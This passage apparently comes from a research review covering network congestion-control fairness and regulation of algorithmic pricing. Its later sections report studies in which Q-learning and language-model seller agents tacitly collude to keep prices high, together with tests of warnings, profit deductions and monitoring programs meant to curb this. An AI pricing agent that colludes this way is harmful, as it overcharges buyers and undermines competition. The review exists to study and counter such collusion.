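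They repeated the experiment with an ordinary queue, starting four Astraea flows 25 seconds apart. Even with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, well inside Astraea's training range, some flows settled at unequal rates. The rates were stable and varied little between runs, so Astraea had learned to settle quickly, but it was no longer exceptionally fair.

If two senders each offer at least 50 megabits per second to a fair-queued link with a capacity of 100 megabits per second, each will receive 50, even if neither ever slows down. A test on that link therefore cannot distinguish a sender that leaves capacity for others from one that takes all it can. A certificate for a sender's fairness should specify the type of queue in the environments it covers, because a result from a fair-queued link is almost no evidence of how fairly the sender would share an ordinary one.

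### Two queues instead of many

L4S (Low Latency, Low Loss, and Scalable Throughput) is a newer design with two queues. One is for senders using algorithms such as Prague, which reacts to early warnings of congestion, and the other is for older traffic such as CUBIC. The router couples the queues, so congestion among the older flows also produces warnings for the newer ones. How the two groups divide the link still depends on how the senders respond.

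Ware and colleagues used their genetic search, HarmGen, to look for harmful L4S settings. The worst relative harm that long Prague flows did to CUBIC was 0.26, compared with 0.81 for BBR. In one of Prague's worst cases, three CUBIC flows competed with three Prague flows and lost 76 per cent of their solo throughput. With equal sharing, they would have lost 50 per cent. Ware and colleagues consider this harm not much worse than what CUBIC flows do to one another.

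BBR's worst case was far more severe. In HarmGen's range, a score above 0.80 is possible only when one newcomer joins five existing flows, so a score of 0.81 means the five CUBIC flows kept about 2 per cent of their solo throughput. But the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the separate queues, because Prague and BBR are also different algorithms. Running Prague through a single queue would help separate the two effects.

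The second queue did not fully protect Prague either. A short Prague flow did little harm to a long Prague flow, with a harm score of 0.07, but a short CUBIC flow cut the long flow's download more sharply. The long flow then recovered slowly because Prague, like Reno, raises its rate in small steps. That could matter to a video service that adopted Prague for its low delay.

### Shares that follow contracts

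Brown and colleagues want an Internet in which everyone can run any congestion control algorithm. They argue that requiring new algorithms to be TCP-friendly holds back better designs. Earlier work proved that, in a simple model of senders that respond to loss, TCP-friendliness conflicts with filling a link fully and quickly. BBR's spread also showed that large companies no longer kept to the requirement.

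They reject fair queuing between individual flows because flows do not pay for Internet access. Customers pay their providers, and providers have agreements with one another. Under their proposal, Recursive Congestion-Shares, each of these agreements would include a share that applies when traffic meets congestion. If customer *i* has a share $s_i$ and sends a fraction $f_{ij}$ of its traffic out through exit *j*, its weight at that exit is

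$$p_{ij} = f_{ij}\, s_i$$

Suppose customer A has a share of 30 and sends half its traffic through an exit, while customer B has a share of 10 and sends all its traffic through it, so their weights there are 15 and 10. If the exit can carry 100 megabits per second and both want more than they can get, A receives 60 and B receives 40. Neither gains by opening more flows or running a more aggressive algorithm.

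The shares are recursive because the next network applies its own agreement with the first provider to all of that provider's traffic. That network does not distinguish A's traffic from B's, so A's larger share has no effect there. Brown and colleagues think this is acceptable because most traffic takes short paths. In a study they cite, 9 per cent of routes from Google's cloud to its clients crossed two or more intermediate networks, but the figure for three other cloud companies was 39 to 51 per cent.

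Many commercial routers already have the necessary mechanisms. But the paper proposes a design without testing it, and its authors say they are "at a loss" about why a provider would adopt it first, since the benefits come only after many have joined.

### Steering buyers towards low prices

In a market, the equivalent of fair queuing would be a platform that gave every seller the same number of customers. Sellers would then gain nothing by cutting prices, so a platform that wants to protect buyers has to steer them towards cheaper sellers instead.

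In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied platform rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. Their simulations with Q-learning sellers showed that such rules can help buyers, but may have to account for past prices and treat sellers unequally.

A calculation for the two-seller market suggests why a simpler rule can fail. If the platform shows buyers only the cheaper product, and picks one at random when the prices are equal, each seller earns an average of 0.27 per round at the monopoly price of 1.925. A seller can double that with the slightest price cut, whereas without the rule the best possible cut raises profit by only 22 per cent.

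But the rule makes price wars more costly for sellers, because competition now pushes prices almost to cost. Sellers that fear a permanent price war can keep the price high if their discount factor is at least about 0.5, compared with 0.40 without the rule. Most simulations use 0.95, which is above both thresholds. If the price stays at 1.925, the rule leaves buyers worse off. They see one product instead of two, and the share who buy falls from 73 to 57 per cent.

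Like a regulator, the platform also has to judge prices without knowing the sellers' costs. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), two sellers choose among 15 prices, and the platform learns a single rule for which products to display. The platform has to commit to that rule before the sellers adapt, and the rule has to work for several combinations of hidden costs.

### Irregular update times

Most simulations make sellers change their prices at the same moment or in strict turns. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) instead gave each of two Q-learning sellers a random clock. They varied how often the sellers updated together and what each seller could see.

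| What a seller sees of its rival | Always updating together | Never updating together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Collusion, if sellers rarely experiment | About the competitive outcome |
| Average price since its own last update | Strong collusion, with punishment of price cuts | Profits barely above those of random pricing |
| Current price | Strong collusion, with punishment | Still strong collusion, with punishment |

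Banchio and Mantegazza described a coupling in which both sellers give up low prices together, and this explains the high prices in the first row. When only one seller can update, it raises its price alone while its rival's price stays low, so the two never return to both charging high prices.

In the middle row, irregular timing apparently stopped the sellers from coordinating, but buyers may still have paid well above the competitive price of 1.47. Under the demand formula, two sellers that drew prices at random from the study's range would charge 1.70 on average and score about 0.4 on the collusion index.

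Conjeaud and colleagues recommend that platforms show sellers averages over time instead of their rivals' current prices. This would be hard to enforce where buyers can see current prices, because a seller's program can collect them from the same public pages. They therefore also suggest regulating that kind of collection.

Petrol markets provide some field evidence. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, and most of the research that Conjeaud and colleagues cite links the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany required stations to publish their prices but let them choose when to change them, and a study of that policy found more competition. The two countries' markets differ in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. Differences in timing also don't always help buyers. The online retailers that Brown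 and MacKay studied updated their prices at different speeds, which probably kept those prices up.

### Penalties for language-model sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three interventions in the two-seller market. Both sellers ran DeepSeek-V3.1 for 300 rounds, and each row of the table averages the last 50 rounds of seven runs. The index here measures price, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

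| Intervention | Price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt that a regulator is watching | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Deduction from profits | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The deduction was based on how much and for how long a seller had overcharged, and was multiplied by a probability of detection. Sellers saw only their reduced profits, and their written plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. From round 251 on, the deduction averaged less than 5 per cent of profit.

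With seven runs each, chance could easily explain the difference between the warning and the deduction in the last column. The deduction also depends on the competitive and monopoly prices. Garra could calculate both, but a real regulator would have to estimate them without knowing the sellers' costs.

The third seller drew its prices at random from around 1.47, the old competitive price. Adding it lowered the competitive benchmark to 1.38, and the two language models priced below that. In the theory of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a rival with random prices kept prices high, but its prices ranged all the way up to the monopoly price. Adding a random seller therefore protects buyers only if its prices are low enough.

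All these figures come from sellers that were prompted not to undermine profitability. With a second prompt, which mentioned that lower prices usually lead to more sales, the average price was 1.40 without any intervention. Changing the owner's instructions lowered prices more than the deduction did, but a regulator cannot count on owners to choose the second prompt.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested enforcement in a larger experiment. Two firms sold two products and chose quantities instead of prices, and each product's price fell as total output rose. Firms can collude in this market by dividing it, so that each takes one product and leaves the other to its rival. The researchers ran six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three with identical models and three mixed, under three sets of rules:

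- no rule
- a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt
- outside enforcement, in which a program watched public market data and moved suspected firms from a warning to a fine to suspension, with ways back to good standing

A penalty deters collusion when its size times the probability of triggering it is at least the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra 10 per round and the program detects it one time in five, the penalty must be at least 50. The rule requires no information about the models, so it can apply to any mixture of vendors.

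Each set of rules had 90 runs, each scored from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). Enforcement lowered the mean score from 3.1 to 1.8 and the number of runs with severe collusion from 45 to 5, while the written ban made no reliable difference.

The effect is large, but a score of 2 still means moderate collusion. The scores measure how far the firms divided the market, which is the behaviour the program punished, and do not directly measure how much buyers gained. Firms under enforcement also received a notice about their status in every round, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

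Written bans have worked better elsewhere. Garra's warning cut the index by more than half, and when Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, their price fell almost to cost. The markets and the wording of the bans differed, so a company that relies on such a ban would have to test it with its own model in its own market.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

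The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on how companies should govern groups of language-model agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) cover agents under one organisation's control. They warn that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, and they recommend that a company test the system in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing it to real consequences. The company would also observe how the system is used, compare it with existing processes, and deliberately attack it.

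The second report, which the Australian government published in August 2026, deals with agents that meet other organisations' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Each controls only its own agents.
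- Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. An organisation can narrow what its own agent is allowed to do, or take part in whatever governance many separate bodies build up.

The paper advises a company to work out which situation it is in, choose controls that fit, and decide whether to deploy at all. After deployment, the company should keep monitoring and recognise which risks it cannot control alone. The paper also shows policymakers where no existing body can act, but it does not recommend particular policies.

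Both reports organise existing research and do not test the practices they recommend. Some related controls have experimental support. Within one system, Paliskara and colleagues found that blocking an order until the agent had read its messages prevented some failures. The closest test of agreed rules in a shared environment is the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, where two firms faced a program that had access to all relevant information. Spera's theorem supports narrowing what agents can do in open settings, but only if every agent in the group stays within the same safe set of capabilities.

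Sanctions also require a reliable way to identify agents, and Reid and colleagues list identity standards among the missing infrastructure. A suspension has little effect if the owner can bring the same agent back under a new name. Fair queuing has a similar weakness, because a user can get a larger share by opening more flows.

### Who would impose the rules

These rules need an operator with authority over the resource. On a network link, the router's owner has that authority and can install fair queuing without asking any sender. Cable companies already divide capacity between homes in a similar way, according to Brown and colleagues. The main obstacle on network links is a lack of incentive, because each owner bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to other people's customers.

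The objection is stronger in markets. Two petrol stations on the same road have no operator above them, so only a government could fix their update times or penalise them. An online marketplace has an operator, but the operator's interests may differ from those of buyers. In the two-seller market, a platform that took a percentage of sales would earn most at a price of about 1.73, where revenue is about 6 per cent higher than at the competitive price.

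*Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) examined this conflict in simulations of a platform whose recommendations steer buyers. When the platform maximised revenue, sellers kept prices relatively high, even if they were trying to sell as many units as possible.

The operator's tools can have the same effect. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people chose pricing strategies on a dashboard like those of online platforms. Default settings and nudges towards higher prices led them to choose algorithms that raised prices, even against opponents who received no nudges. Advice from a language model did not strengthen the effect. A regulator would therefore have to inspect the platform's defaults and display rules as well as the sellers' programs.
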